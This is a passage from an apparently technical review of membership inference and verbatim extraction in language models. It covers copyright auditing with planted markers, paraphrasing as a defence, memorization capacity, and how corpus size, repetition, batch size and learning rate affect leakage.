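Zhang, Das and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They argue that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of such a test for an existing model. This rate is how often the test would give a positive result for a model like this one if its developer had left out the disputed text. Measuring it directly would require pre-training the model again many times without that text.

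Other texts are a valid comparison only if they are interchangeable with the disputed one, apart from whether the model trained on them. A famous novel has no such counterpart. Reviews, summaries and quotations of it are common on the web, so a model could predict it unusually well without having trained on the book itself. An obscure novel from the same year would have a higher loss even if the model had trained on neither book.

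One reply is to look harder for controls, which a developer's random held-out split would provide. Blind baselines can make a positive result on matched texts more credible, but they cannot rule out a difference that nobody thought to measure. The objection is therefore strongest for single famous works and weaker for large collections from which someone held texts back at random.

The number of tests matters as well. A publisher who tests 1,000 books at a 1% false-positive rate should expect about ten flags even if the developer used none of them. If the publisher presents only the flagged books, the court also needs to know that about 990 others were tested and not flagged.

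Courts may also have better evidence than a statistical test. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US ruling on the use of books for training. The judge relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. Ertan and colleagues expect technical evidence to matter more when the developer admits nothing.

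### Randomly chosen markers

A rights holder can avoid the problem of finding controls by planting markers in the text before training. Meeus and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called the markers copyright traps. When the rights holder chooses a marker at random, the random choice determines the false-positive rate.

Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 nonsense sentences by the same random procedure, draws one by lot, puts it on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. After the model's release, the publisher computes the loss on all 1,000. If the developer did not train on the website or a copy of it, the published sentence is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The probability that it ranks among the $r$ lowest of $N$ sentences by chance is

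$$p=\frac{r}{N}$$

If the sentence that was used ranks first among the 1,000, $p$ is one in 1,000. This calculation requires no assumption about the model, the rest of the corpus or the distribution of losses. Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply because the 999 unused sentences are true random controls. The publisher must be able to prove that it made the draw before the test, for example by depositing the full list with a third party.

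A valid test can still have little power. If training on a marker shifted its score by 0.18 standard deviations, one marker would rarely stand out from its 999 alternatives. But a publisher can put a different marker on each of $m$ pages and compare each with its own unused alternatives. If each marker has many alternatives, the expected combined z-score is about $d\sqrt{m}$, where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations, so 250 markers would give 2.8. A comparison with matched controls would need 500 texts in each group to reach the same z-score, because the averages of both groups are noisy. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts most vulnerable to LiRA tended to be longer and to contain rarer words, which suggests using long, unusual markers.

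Such markers can't help with books that developers have already collected. Quality filters may remove markers that are nonsense sentences, and deduplication may remove a marker that the publisher repeats to make it easier to detect. A detected marker shows only that its text reached the corpus, possibly through a copy on someone else's website.

Planted markers can also look like normal text or code. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes several types and evaluates them in 36,000 simulated trials, without training a language model on them. It reports an overall AUC of 0.892, with code patterns and planted phrases above 0.90. At a 1% false-positive rate, one simulated configuration with a 7-billion-parameter model multiplied the odds of membership by 73, enough to raise a prior of 1% to 42%. The simulation took its signal strengths from earlier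 research on membership inference, so the results show how well detection would work if planted markers left traces that strong in a real model.

### A developer who rewrites the text

A developer who expects a lawsuit could paraphrase books before training on them. Ertan and colleagues describe this as a dispute between three parties. A prosecutor presents a text and the model's responses to it, the accused developer may have rewritten its training data, and a judge has to decide without seeing the corpus. They require a reliable test to give nearly the same score to a text and any rewrite that keeps its meaning.

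To test whether current attacks meet this requirement, they wrote SAGE, a program that rewrites documents. It leaves headings, citations and code unchanged and has a language model write three paraphrases of each prose passage. It then keeps the one that best balances similar meaning with different wording. It judges similarity of meaning by comparing the features that each version activates inside a separate small language model.

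Ertan and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three epochs, either on original texts from MIMIR or on SAGE's paraphrases. In both cases, they ran nine attacks using the original wording. The attacks detected some signal when the model had trained on the originals and did much worse when it had trained on the paraphrases, although some leakage remained in certain fine-tuning setups. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not enough by itself for copyright auditing.

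The experiment used fine-tuning, where members are easier to detect than in pre-training, so paraphrasing would probably hide a text at least as well in a pre-training corpus. Paraphrasing causes missed detections rather than false accusations. It therefore weakens a developer's claim that a negative result proves innocence, but a positive result from a well-controlled test remains as strong as before. Under the exact definition of membership, the negative result is correct because the original wording was not in the training data, but the court may be asking a broader question than whether that exact wording was included.

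A test that ignored wording altogether could wrongly flag a novel because the model had trained on a detailed plot summary, just as near-duplicates cause false positives in exact-match tests. Random markers do not solve the rewriting problem either, since a paraphrasing program can drop or alter a planted sentence. In the marker simulation, the AUC was above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing, but this result depends on the assumption that some of a marker's meaning survives the rewriting and leaves a trace in the model.

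## How corpus size and repeated passes change the signal

A membership test can fail because the attack is crude or because training left little trace of the text. The strength of that trace depends heavily on the size of the corpus and how many passes the developer makes over it.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

Ordinary text is a poor material for measuring how much a model can store, because a low loss may come from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random strings. No random string helps to predict another, so if a model predicts one better than chance, its weights must hold information about that particular string. The measurement works as follows:

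1. Draw a set of strings, choosing every token at random with equal probabilities.
2. Train a model on the set.
3. For each string, compute how many bits it takes to specify the string with the help of the model's probabilities, and subtract this from the number of bits it takes without the model.
4. Add up the differences over all the strings, and repeat with larger sets until the total stops growing.

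For a string of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the difference in step 3 is

$$\text{stored bits}=n\log_2 V+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without the model, each token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to specify, so the string takes 704 bits. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, each token takes 2 bits and the string takes 128. The model then holds $704 - 128 = 576$ bits of information about the string.

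The total amount a model memorizes grows with the size of the training set until it levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and the 2026 conference version of their paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure. A model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of the strings in the example completely. If it trained on 50,000 of them, it could hold at most 72 bits of each on average.

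On ordinary text, memorization also grows until the model's capacity is full. Total memorization then falls as the model begins to generalize, learning patterns that also hold for new text. Memorization per text therefore falls because more texts share the capacity and general patterns take up more of it.

Other studies have measured fewer than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the same kind of test on six tiny transformers, the smallest of which stored about 4,900 bits. Each example was a run of random tokens with one random answer to predict. A line fitted to the six models' results gives 0.78 bits per parameter plus a fixed 625 bits, and a line forced through zero gives 0.83 bits per parameter. Both fits use the most that each model stored on any dataset tried, so the true capacity may be higher. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language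 Models*, found two bits per parameter for factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country, even when each weight was stored in only eight bits. They counted only facts that a model can recall when asked, which is less than all the information in its weights.

### What the capacity allows per text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3 8B can hold 28.8 billion bits. Dividing that capacity evenly among 15 trillion training tokens gives about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the average would be 0.0004 bits per token. Both averages overstate memorization because the same weights also hold the model's grammar and general knowledge.

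A text of 1,000 tokens gets 1.9 bits of the model's capacity on average. If all of that went into predicting the text, it would lower the loss by about 0.0013 nats per token, which is much smaller than the ordinary differences in loss between texts.

An average this low still leaves room for large exceptions. Suppose a model's general knowledge leaves about three bits of uncertainty per token in an unfamiliar text. Storing a 1,000-token text word for word would then take 3,000 bits, and one percent of Llama 3 8B's capacity would be enough for 96,000 such texts. Memorizing all of them in full would barely change an AUC, because they would be only about one in 156,000 of the texts in the corpus.

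Memorization is uneven. Morris and colleagues found that texts with rare words were memorized more than others. Hayes and colleagues found that these texts, along with texts containing symbols missing from the model's vocabulary, were the most vulnerable to LiRA.

A low average does not rule out membership inference either, since recognizing a text takes much less information than reproducing it. A lookup table that accepts every member and wrongly accepts one non-member in four needs about two bits per member, hardly more than the 1.9 bits available for each 1,000-token text. Training doesn't build such a table, because it adjusts the weights to predict tokens, but we still can't judge how well the attacks work from the capacity figure alone.

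### A scaling law for the loss attack

Morris and colleagues went on to measure how the success of a simple attack depends on the size of the corpus. The attack compares a text's loss with one threshold for all texts. They report its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When half of the test texts are members, an attack that flags half of them at random scores 0.5. (Flagging every text would score 0.67, so 0.5 means chance only if the threshold flags about half.) The fitted law is

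$$F_1=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+1.34\,\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r-33.14)\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The 2025 text defines $r$ as the model's capacity divided by the size of the corpus, which must be a slip. As the corpus grows without limit, that ratio goes to zero and the formula gives an F1 score of 1.0, meaning a perfect attack. If $r$ is instead corpus size divided by capacity, the score falls to 0.5, as it should. The formula's constants also fit this definition, reproducing the results below if $r$ is about 15.4 times the number of distinct training tokens per parameter.

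To check the law, Morris and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three corpora made of 64-token sequences.

| Sequences in the corpus | Distinct tokens per parameter | F1 from the law, with the ratio inverted | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.546 |

The law does well here, considering that the model is larger than most in the study. But even the largest corpus has only about 7 tokens per parameter, roughly a third of the compute-optimal amount, so predictions above that ratio are extrapolations. The law predicts an F1 score of 0.51 at 10 tokens per parameter, 0.500 at 20, and still 0.500 at 1,875, the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

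Morris and colleagues also do not report the number of epochs for these three runs. They generally train for a million updates on batches of 2,048 sequences. If they did so here, the model made about 109 passes over the smallest corpus, 27 over the middle one and 12 over the largest. The fall in the F1 score would then reflect fewer passes as well as more text, and the law would describe models trained for many epochs, which most models pre-trained today are not.

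### Why LiRA beats the law's prediction

LiRA had AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 on Hayes and colleagues' single-epoch models at 20 tokens per parameter. The law predicts chance performance at that ratio, but this doesn't contradict the LiRA results, because the law describes only the average performance of the plain loss attack, which uses the same threshold for every text. LiRA instead compares each text's loss with the loss expected for that text.

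An attack can detect a small drop in loss more reliably if it knows each text's expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on a text lowers its loss by 0.03. If losses differ between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the drop is 0.06 standard deviations, and an attack that uses a single threshold for all texts has an AUC of 0.517. If the loss on any one text varies between training runs with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same drop is 0.6 standard deviations, and an attack that knows each text's expected loss has an AUC of 0.66.

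Duan and colleagues' loss attack reached an AUC of 0.513 on the largest Pythia, at about 17 tokens per parameter, while LiRA reached 0.678 on a 140-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Text length may also affect these results. Hayes and colleagues' texts averaged about 400 tokens, which gives an attack more text to use than the 64-token sequences the law is based on.

### More passes over the same text

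Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repeated passes directly, again with LiRA and 128 reference models. The models in the first two rows of the table processed the same total number of tokens, but one was trained on 2.2 million texts once and the other on half as many twice.

| Parameters | Distinct texts | Distinct tokens per parameter | AUC after the first pass | AUC after later passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
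| 44 million | 2.2 million | 20 | 0.620 | (one pass only) |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 10 | 0.628 | 0.744 after 2 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 20 | 0.573 | 0.797 after 10 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 1.5 | 0.604 | 0.864 after 2, 0.944 after 3, nearly 1 after 13 |

Halving the corpus barely raised the AUC after one pass, from 0.620 to 0.628. Nearly all of the increase came with the second pass. The effect of a further pass seems to depend on how much other text there is. Two passes at 1.5 tokens per parameter exposed members more than ten passes at 20 tokens per parameter.

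These AUCs describe the whole ranking, but the results differ at low false-positive rates. In the two-epoch run, the true-positive rate there was no better after the second pass than after the first, and at some thresholds it was lower. The ten-epoch run showed the same pattern, which Hayes and colleagues do not explain. A tester who needs a very low false-positive rate can't assume that a model trained for several epochs is easier to attack.

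The last row of the table also supports the suspicion about the scaling law. At 1.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the law predicts an F1 score of 0.89 for the plain loss attack. If scores follow normal curves and the threshold flags half of the texts, that is an AUC of about 0.96. LiRA, a much stronger attack working on longer texts, reached an AUC of only 0.604 after one pass and 0.944 after three. The law's high scores for small corpora therefore almost certainly depend on repeated training, and applying it to a model trained for a single epoch on a small corpus will overestimate the risk.

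Duan and colleagues found a similar effect of repeated passes in 2024, using weaker attacks on larger models. They tested 2.8-billion-parameter models from Datablations, an earlier project on training with limited data. Each model had processed 55 billion tokens from C4, counting repeats, but the number of passes ranged from one to 14. The model trained for 14 passes had only about 3.9 billion distinct tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. Attack success rose roughly linearly with the number of passes.

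This design changes both the number of passes and the number of distinct texts, because the total is fixed. Hayes and colleagues' result after the first of two passes suggests that the repetition matters more than the smaller corpus, at least when the corpus is only halved. Duan and colleagues also found that the reference-model attack improved considerably when models were trained for many epochs or on little data. Their explanation is that correcting for a text's difficulty helps most when the model has memorized members.

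A model can also see the same text several times in a single epoch if the training mix upsamples a source, meaning it includes extra copies. Duan and colleagues warn that heavy upsampling may increase leakage in the same way as more epochs. The Olmo 3 mix, for instance, contains the average code file about three times. Removing duplicates should therefore make attacks harder, and the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile were indeed less exposed than those trained on the original.

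### Corpus size in a single pass

When a model is trained for only one epoch, a smaller corpus does not always make its texts easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. LiRA's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts, or 2.9 tokens per parameter, and was under 0.7 for very small and very large corpora.

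The capacity argument predicts the fall for large corpora. For small ones, the likely cause is too little training. At 128 texts per batch, one pass over 50,000 texts gives the model only about 390 updates. Its weights are still close to their random starting values, and it predicts members and non-members almost equally badly. Morris and colleagues' models avoided this problem if they trained for many passes, which would explain why their F1 scores kept rising as the corpus shrank.

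Duan and colleagues saw the same rise and fall within single training runs. They attacked copies of the Pythia models saved after 1,000 updates, after every 5,000 updates up to 95,000, and after 99,000, near the end of the first epoch. Each update used about 2.1 million tokens. They tested every copy on the same 1,000 non-members and on 1,000 members taken from documents in that copy's last 100 updates, so that the time since training on the members was equal for every copy.

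Attack success started near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand updates and then declined slowly. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model is still warming up at first and has a high loss on all text, then overfits the limited text it has processed, and later generalizes better as it processes more. The 12-billion-parameter model had processed about 0.9 tokens per parameter after 5,000 updates and about 17 after the full epoch. Attack success on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, stayed near chance throughout.

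The slow decline is consistent with each document leaving less of a trace as the amount of training text grows, but it doesn't isolate that effect. EleutherAI lowered Pythia's learning rate during training, so late documents also moved the weights less than early ones. Hayes and colleagues avoided comparing early and late documents by using separate models, but the models with smaller corpora also received fewer updates.

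### Larger models on the same corpus

A larger model has more capacity for the same text, so its training texts should be easier to detect. To test this, Hayes and colleagues kept the corpus at 8.3 million texts, trained models of ten sizes for one epoch, and repeated this 16 times with different random seeds. The average true-positive rate rose steadily with model size at every false-positive rate they checked. The trend was much less regular for the compute-optimal models, whose corpora grew with model size.

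The rise came with more variation between runs, which was greatest for large models at low false-positive rates. At those rates the attack failed badly on one of the larger targets, although its AUC on that target was similar to its AUC on the others. The cause of the rise is also unclear. Hayes and colleagues examined three texts and found that the gap between the losses with and without training on the text did not change significantly with model size. Three texts are too few to be conclusive, but they don't support the simple explanation that training lowers a bigger model's loss further on every member.

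The Pythia models allow a similar comparison because they were all trained on the same corpus. The table shows Duan and colleagues' AUCs on the whole Pile after about one epoch.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss attack | Reference-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3,000 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| 160 million | 1,300 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| 1.4 billion | 150 | 0.504 | 0.521 |
| 2.8 billion | 74 | 0.507 | 0.530 |
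| 6.9 billion | 30 | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| 12 billion | 17 | 0.513 | 0.558 |

Both attacks improve with model size, but the plain loss attack gains only 0.010, about as much as sampling error could produce. The reference-model attack gains 0.047. Some of that gain may come from the choice of reference, because StableLM has 3 billion parameters and may suit the larger targets better. Attack performance also generally rises with size on GPT-Neo, an older family of models trained on the Pile.

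Present-day models have billions of parameters, but their ratio of tokens to parameters resembles that of the smallest Pythias, which puts them closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. The first OLMo models are a better guide because they are fairly large and had long training runs. The 1-billion-parameter version trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 3,000 per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 2.5 trillion, or about 360 per parameter. On C4 texts, Duan and colleagues' loss attack scored 0.515 against the smaller model and 0.516 against the larger, so the larger model was no more exposed at these ratios. On Reddit posts it scored 0.464 and 0.463, both below chance, which suggests that the members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to training.

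These near-chance scores agree with the scaling law, but they come from weak attacks. In LiRA's test with the fixed corpus, the highest ratio was about 330 tokens per parameter, on the 10-million-parameter model. LiRA's true-positive rates were lower on that model than on the other nine sizes. That ratio is close to OLMo 7B's but less than a fifth of Llama 3 8B's.

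## What batch size, learning rate and training order do

Even when the model and corpus are fixed and training makes only one pass over the corpus, developers still have to choose a batch size, a learning rate and an order for the texts. People often argue that today's very large pre-training batches make individual texts hard to detect.

### The averaging argument

In plain gradient descent, one update changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

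$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla L(x_j)$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts in the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L(x_j)$ is the gradient of the loss on text $x_j$. The rule multiplies each text's gradient by $\eta/B$, so a text in a larger batch changes the weights less. *Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024) argues that averaging over more texts leaves less information about any one of them in the weights.

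Batch size affects the number of updates in a training run as well as each text's share of an update. Suppose a corpus has 8 million texts. One pass takes 8,000 updates with batches of 1,000 texts, or 2,000 updates with batches of 4,000. Either way, the run adds up 8 million gradients, one per text. At a fixed learning rate, the larger batch makes every text's contribution to the weights a quarter as large, including that of the text under test. But developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size. If they raise it fourfold here, each contribution is as large as before.

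To detect a text, an attacker has to distinguish its push on the weights from the variation that the other texts cause. Suppose the gradients of $N$ texts are about equally long and, apart from what they have in common, point in unrelated directions. One text's push is then about $1/\sqrt{N}$ as long as the combined push, or about one part in 2,800 for 8 million texts. The batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ cancel out of this ratio. The calculation is rough, because gradients change as the weights change, and the batch size and learning rate affect the path the weights take.

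Differentially private training adds random noise to every update. A larger batch spreads that noise over more texts, so the noise degrades the model less for the same level of privacy protection. Ordinary pre-training adds no such noise, so large batches don't have this benefit there.

### Gradient uniqueness

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) arrive at a similar cancellation more formally in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*. They assume that the developer trains on a random half of a known pool of texts. For update $i$ and a text $x$ with gradient $g_i(x)$, they define gradient uniqueness as

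$$U_i(x)=g_i(x)^{\top}S_i^{+}\,g_i(x),\qquad S_i=\sum_{z\ne x}g_i(z)\,g_i(z)^{\top}$$

The sum runs over all the other texts in the pool, and $S_i^{+}$ is the inverse of $S_i$, or its pseudoinverse if $S_i$ has no inverse. The value is high when the text's gradient points in a direction that few other gradients share. For example, if all gradients lay along one line, the value would be the square of the text's gradient divided by the sum of the squares of the others. With 1,000 other gradients of the same size, that is 0.001.

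Their main result is an upper limit on how much the final weights can reveal about whether a text was in the training half. The limit rises with the text's gradient uniqueness, summed over all updates. Batch size cancels out of the uniqueness formula because averaging over the batch shrinks the text's contribution and the variation from other texts by the same factor.

The theory therefore weakens the simple averaging argument, but it does not imply that larger batches expose more about the training texts. Its upper limit on what an attack can reveal adds up over updates, so a run with fewer updates would have a lower limit if each text's uniqueness stayed the same. An upper limit also doesn't show how much a real attack would reveal.

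The derivation assumes that averaged gradients roughly follow a normal distribution and that no text's gradient has a direction entirely its own. The second assumption can fail when a model has more weights than there are texts. Hayes and colleagues' model, for example, had 140 million weights and 7 million texts. Abdelghafar and colleagues varied the batch size and learning rate of a small image classifier and found that average uniqueness closely tracked an attack's AUC. They warn that such trends may not hold for other datasets and attacks.

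### Planted secrets in small networks

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured the effect of batch size on a planted secret. They added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number to five megabytes of financial news and trained small recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, to predict the text character by character. They then measured the secret's exposure:

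$$\text{exposure}=\log_2\frac{N}{r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible secrets, and $r$ is the planted secret's rank, where rank 1 is the most likely secret under the model. Exposure puts the rank test for randomly chosen markers on a logarithmic scale, so a $p$ of one in 1,000 corresponds to an exposure of about 10. A secret in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and one that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30.

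The table gives the average exposure over ten models for three network sizes. Within each network size, the models were trained for the same number of epochs at every batch size, and their final losses on training and test text were nearly identical.

| Texts per batch | 50 units | 150 units | 250 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
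| 128 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 35.4 |
| 256 | 12.3 | 26.4 | 31.2 |
| 512 | 14.2 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| 1,024 | 15.7 | 26.7 | 24.4 |

Some exposure values are above 30 because the experimenters estimated exposure from a fitted curve instead of ranking all billion numbers. In the largest network, the secret ranked in about the top 1.2% of the numbers with batches of 16, and probably first with batches of 128. Exposure then fell as batches grew further, but at 1,024 it was still much higher than at 16. In the smallest network, exposure rose with each increase in batch size.

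This is good evidence against the averaging argument because the losses matched, so the large-batch models had not simply overfitted more. But a random number is an extreme case of text that the rest of the corpus doesn't help to predict, and the networks trained on it again in every epoch.

### Verbatim recall in Llama-style models

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to present-day pre-training, in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained Llama-architecture models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from old books on Project Gutenberg. They chose groups of 500 book excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long, and included every excerpt in a group the same number of times, from 1 to 128 depending on the group. A single pass over the corpus therefore gave results for many levels of repetition.

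The batch-size test used 1-billion-parameter models trained with batches of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million tokens. The total number of training tokens stayed the same, so the number of updates fell from 170,005 with the smallest batch to 42,501 with the largest. Each model received the start of an excerpt and continued it by choosing the most likely token at every step. The test then compared the 500 tokens it generated with the true continuation.

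Their measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, whether or not the tokens are adjacent, divided by the length of the true continuation. If the true text is "the ferry leaves at six on weekdays" and the model writes "the boat leaves at six most days", the shared sequence is "the leaves at six". With each word counted as one token, Rouge-L is 4/7, or 0.57. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because common words line up by chance.

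Larger batches raised Rouge-L, mostly for excerpts that the models had trained on more than 32 times. The largest gap between the 0.5-million and 2-million batches was about 0.15, or about 75 more tokens in the right order out of 500.

Xu and colleagues list one learning rate for models of this size and do not mention raising it for larger batches. If it stayed the same, each copy of an excerpt should have changed the weights less in a larger batch, and by the averaging argument, recall should be lower, not higher. But the larger batches also produced worse models, with a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 22.86 for the largest batches and 18.71 for the smallest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of fewer updates, and a developer who tuned the learning rate for each batch size might see a different gap. All the models used the same random seed,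 so the variation between runs is unknown.

The result is also weak evidence about text seen once. With the smallest batches, Rouge-L was 0.18 for excerpts seen either once or eight times, no better than for unrelated passages. Training still had an effect, since the model's perplexity on the true continuation was 26.0 after one exposure and 12.7 after eight. A membership test based on loss might detect such an effect even when the model doesn't reproduce the text verbatim.

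### Batch size and membership inference

Amit and colleagues found that the AUC of a membership inference attack fell as batches grew, which supports the averaging argument. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Flan-T5 to classify film reviews or detect hateful tweets. They trained each model for ten epochs with batches of 16 to 256 texts, and adjusted the learning rate so that models for the same task reached about the same test accuracy.

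Overfitting may explain this. At a fixed number of epochs, a model trained with batches of 16 gets 16 times as many updates as one trained with batches of 256. Amit and colleagues present the experiment as a test of how the number of updates affects overtraining. They matched the models on test accuracy but not on training loss, so the small-batch models may have fitted their training texts more closely. Carlini, Liu and colleagues matched training and test loss and found the opposite trend, although they used different models and measured exposure instead of AUC.

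No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of batch size on membership inference for pre-training text seen once. Duan and colleagues did not vary the batch size in their tests on the Pile. The Pythia models they attacked were trained with about 2.1 million tokens per update, while Hayes and colleagues' models were trained with roughly 51,000. LiRA achieved higher AUCs on Hayes and colleagues' models than Duan and colleagues' attacks did on Pythia, but the attack, corpus and model sizes also differ, so the comparison is not evidence about batch size. A proper test would run LiRA on models trained with several batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned for each.

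Such a test would also need larger batches than the existing experiments used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches are about 47 times the size of the largest in Xu and colleagues' experiment. For now, a large batch size is not a good reason to assume that a model's training texts are safe.

### Recent texts and forgotten ones

A text's position in the training run also affects how easily an attacker can recognize it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of the financial news, without shuffling and with the secret near the start of every epoch, and measured the secret's exposure after each update. Exposure jumped right after the batch with the secret, then fluctuated and mostly declined while the model trained on other text. Some of the information lasted, however, and exposure rose from 3 after the first epoch (the secret ranked in the top eighth of possible numbers) to 8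 after the third (the top 1 in 256).

Hayes and colleagues found a similar recency effect in a 140-million-parameter language model trained for one epoch. They estimated the probability that LiRA would correctly classify each text as a member, and plotted it against the update in which the model trained on that text. The probabilities tended to be higher for texts used near the end of training. Texts in the same update could still differ by more than 15 percentage points, so position explains only part of the variation.

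The learning rate complicates this pattern. Developers usually lower it during training, so texts seen late in training change the weights less, but the model also has less time to forget them.

A study will therefore tend to overstate the risk for the whole corpus if it takes all its members from the end of training, and to understate it if it takes them from the beginning. Duan and colleagues' tests on saved copies of Pythia used only recent members, which should have favoured the attacks. When developers repeat some of their best material in a second stage of training, as Olmo 3's do, those texts are recent as well as repeated.

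### Longer texts

Length also affects detection. Hayes and colleagues found that the 1,000 members LiRA was most likely to recognize tended to be longer than the 1,000 it was least likely to recognize and the 1,000 whose probability of being recognized was closest to one half.

Averaging over more tokens probably explains part of this. Suppose training lowers the loss per token equally in short and long texts, and random differences between training runs affect each token independently. The noise in the average loss then shrinks with the square root of the length, while the drop caused by training stays the same. Making a text four times as long would double the shift in standard deviations, enough to raise the AUC from 0.55 to 0.60. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true gain should be smaller.

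### Changes in the learning rate

The evidence on the learning rate is less direct. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for one epoch and for ten, and the AUC after the first epoch was about 0.1 lower in the ten-epoch run. They believe the learning rate explains the difference. The longer run may have lowered its rate over all ten epochs, so the rate was still high at the end of the first and recent updates overwrote more of what the model had learned from earlier texts.

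This was not a controlled comparison, however. Deliberately changing the learning-rate schedule in a separate test had a modest effect on LiRA. The learning rate can probably change an attack's AUC, but the evidence doesn't support a rule such as "a higher rate exposes more texts".

Earlier work also found that training settings can affect how much a model memorizes even when they barely change its accuracy. Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a random eight-word sequence five times in 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text and trained many models with different settings. The most accurate model memorized the sequence well enough for an attacker to extract it, while others with similar accuracy memorized much less. In smaller character-level models of equal accuracy, they found no statistically significant difference in exposure among six optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates),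 or between shuffling the data and drawing batches with replacement.

Developers who audit a planned model by training a test version should copy the final model's batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates as closely as they can, because two models with similar loss may have memorized different amounts.

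## Measuring extraction when the start of the text is known

Privacy and copyright disputes often turn on whether a model will output a text, not just on whether training left a trace of it. The usual measurement is discoverable extraction:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a training document.
2. Give the model the first 50, called the prefix.
3. Generate 50 more tokens by greedy decoding, which picks the model's most likely token at every step.
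4. Count the text as extracted if the output is identical to the document's next 50 tokens, called the suffix.

The extraction rate is the share of sampled texts that pass the test. The person running the test needs the training text to check the result, but a real attacker might have only the prefix, such as the opening of a leaked email.

### How the settings change the rate

Shorter suffixes give higher extraction rates. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data when the suffix had 10 tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.61% with 50-token suffixes on another sample of the model's Wikipedia training text. Some of the 10-token matches are only good guesses, which is why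 most studies use longer suffixes.

The length of the prefix also varies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, and other work that used 32 tokens for both prefix and suffix. A longer prefix generally raises the extraction rate because it leaves less doubt about which document should follow, although *Leak It* found that 16 tokens were enough in its tests on Pythia models.

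The choice of texts can affect the measured rate even more than these settings. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, the greedy rate was 0.76% for Pythia 1B and lower for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, recovered about half of the suffixes in a public extraction benchmark from the same GPT-Neo model. They generated 20 candidates per prefix and kept the most likely one, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The benchmark's creators deliberately chose texts that are fairly easy to extract. A rate from either collection is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for the whole corpus.

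### Why one greedy run undercounts

Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most likely passage. Suppose a model has memorized a timetable in which the next word is "ferry". The model gives "boat" a probability of 0.5 and "ferry" 0.4. After "ferry", it gives the rest of the timetable a probability of 0.9, while the greedy continuation after "boat" has a probability of 0.1. The memorized passage therefore has a probability of 0.36 and the greedy passage 0.05, but greedy decoding always produces the passage that starts with "boat".

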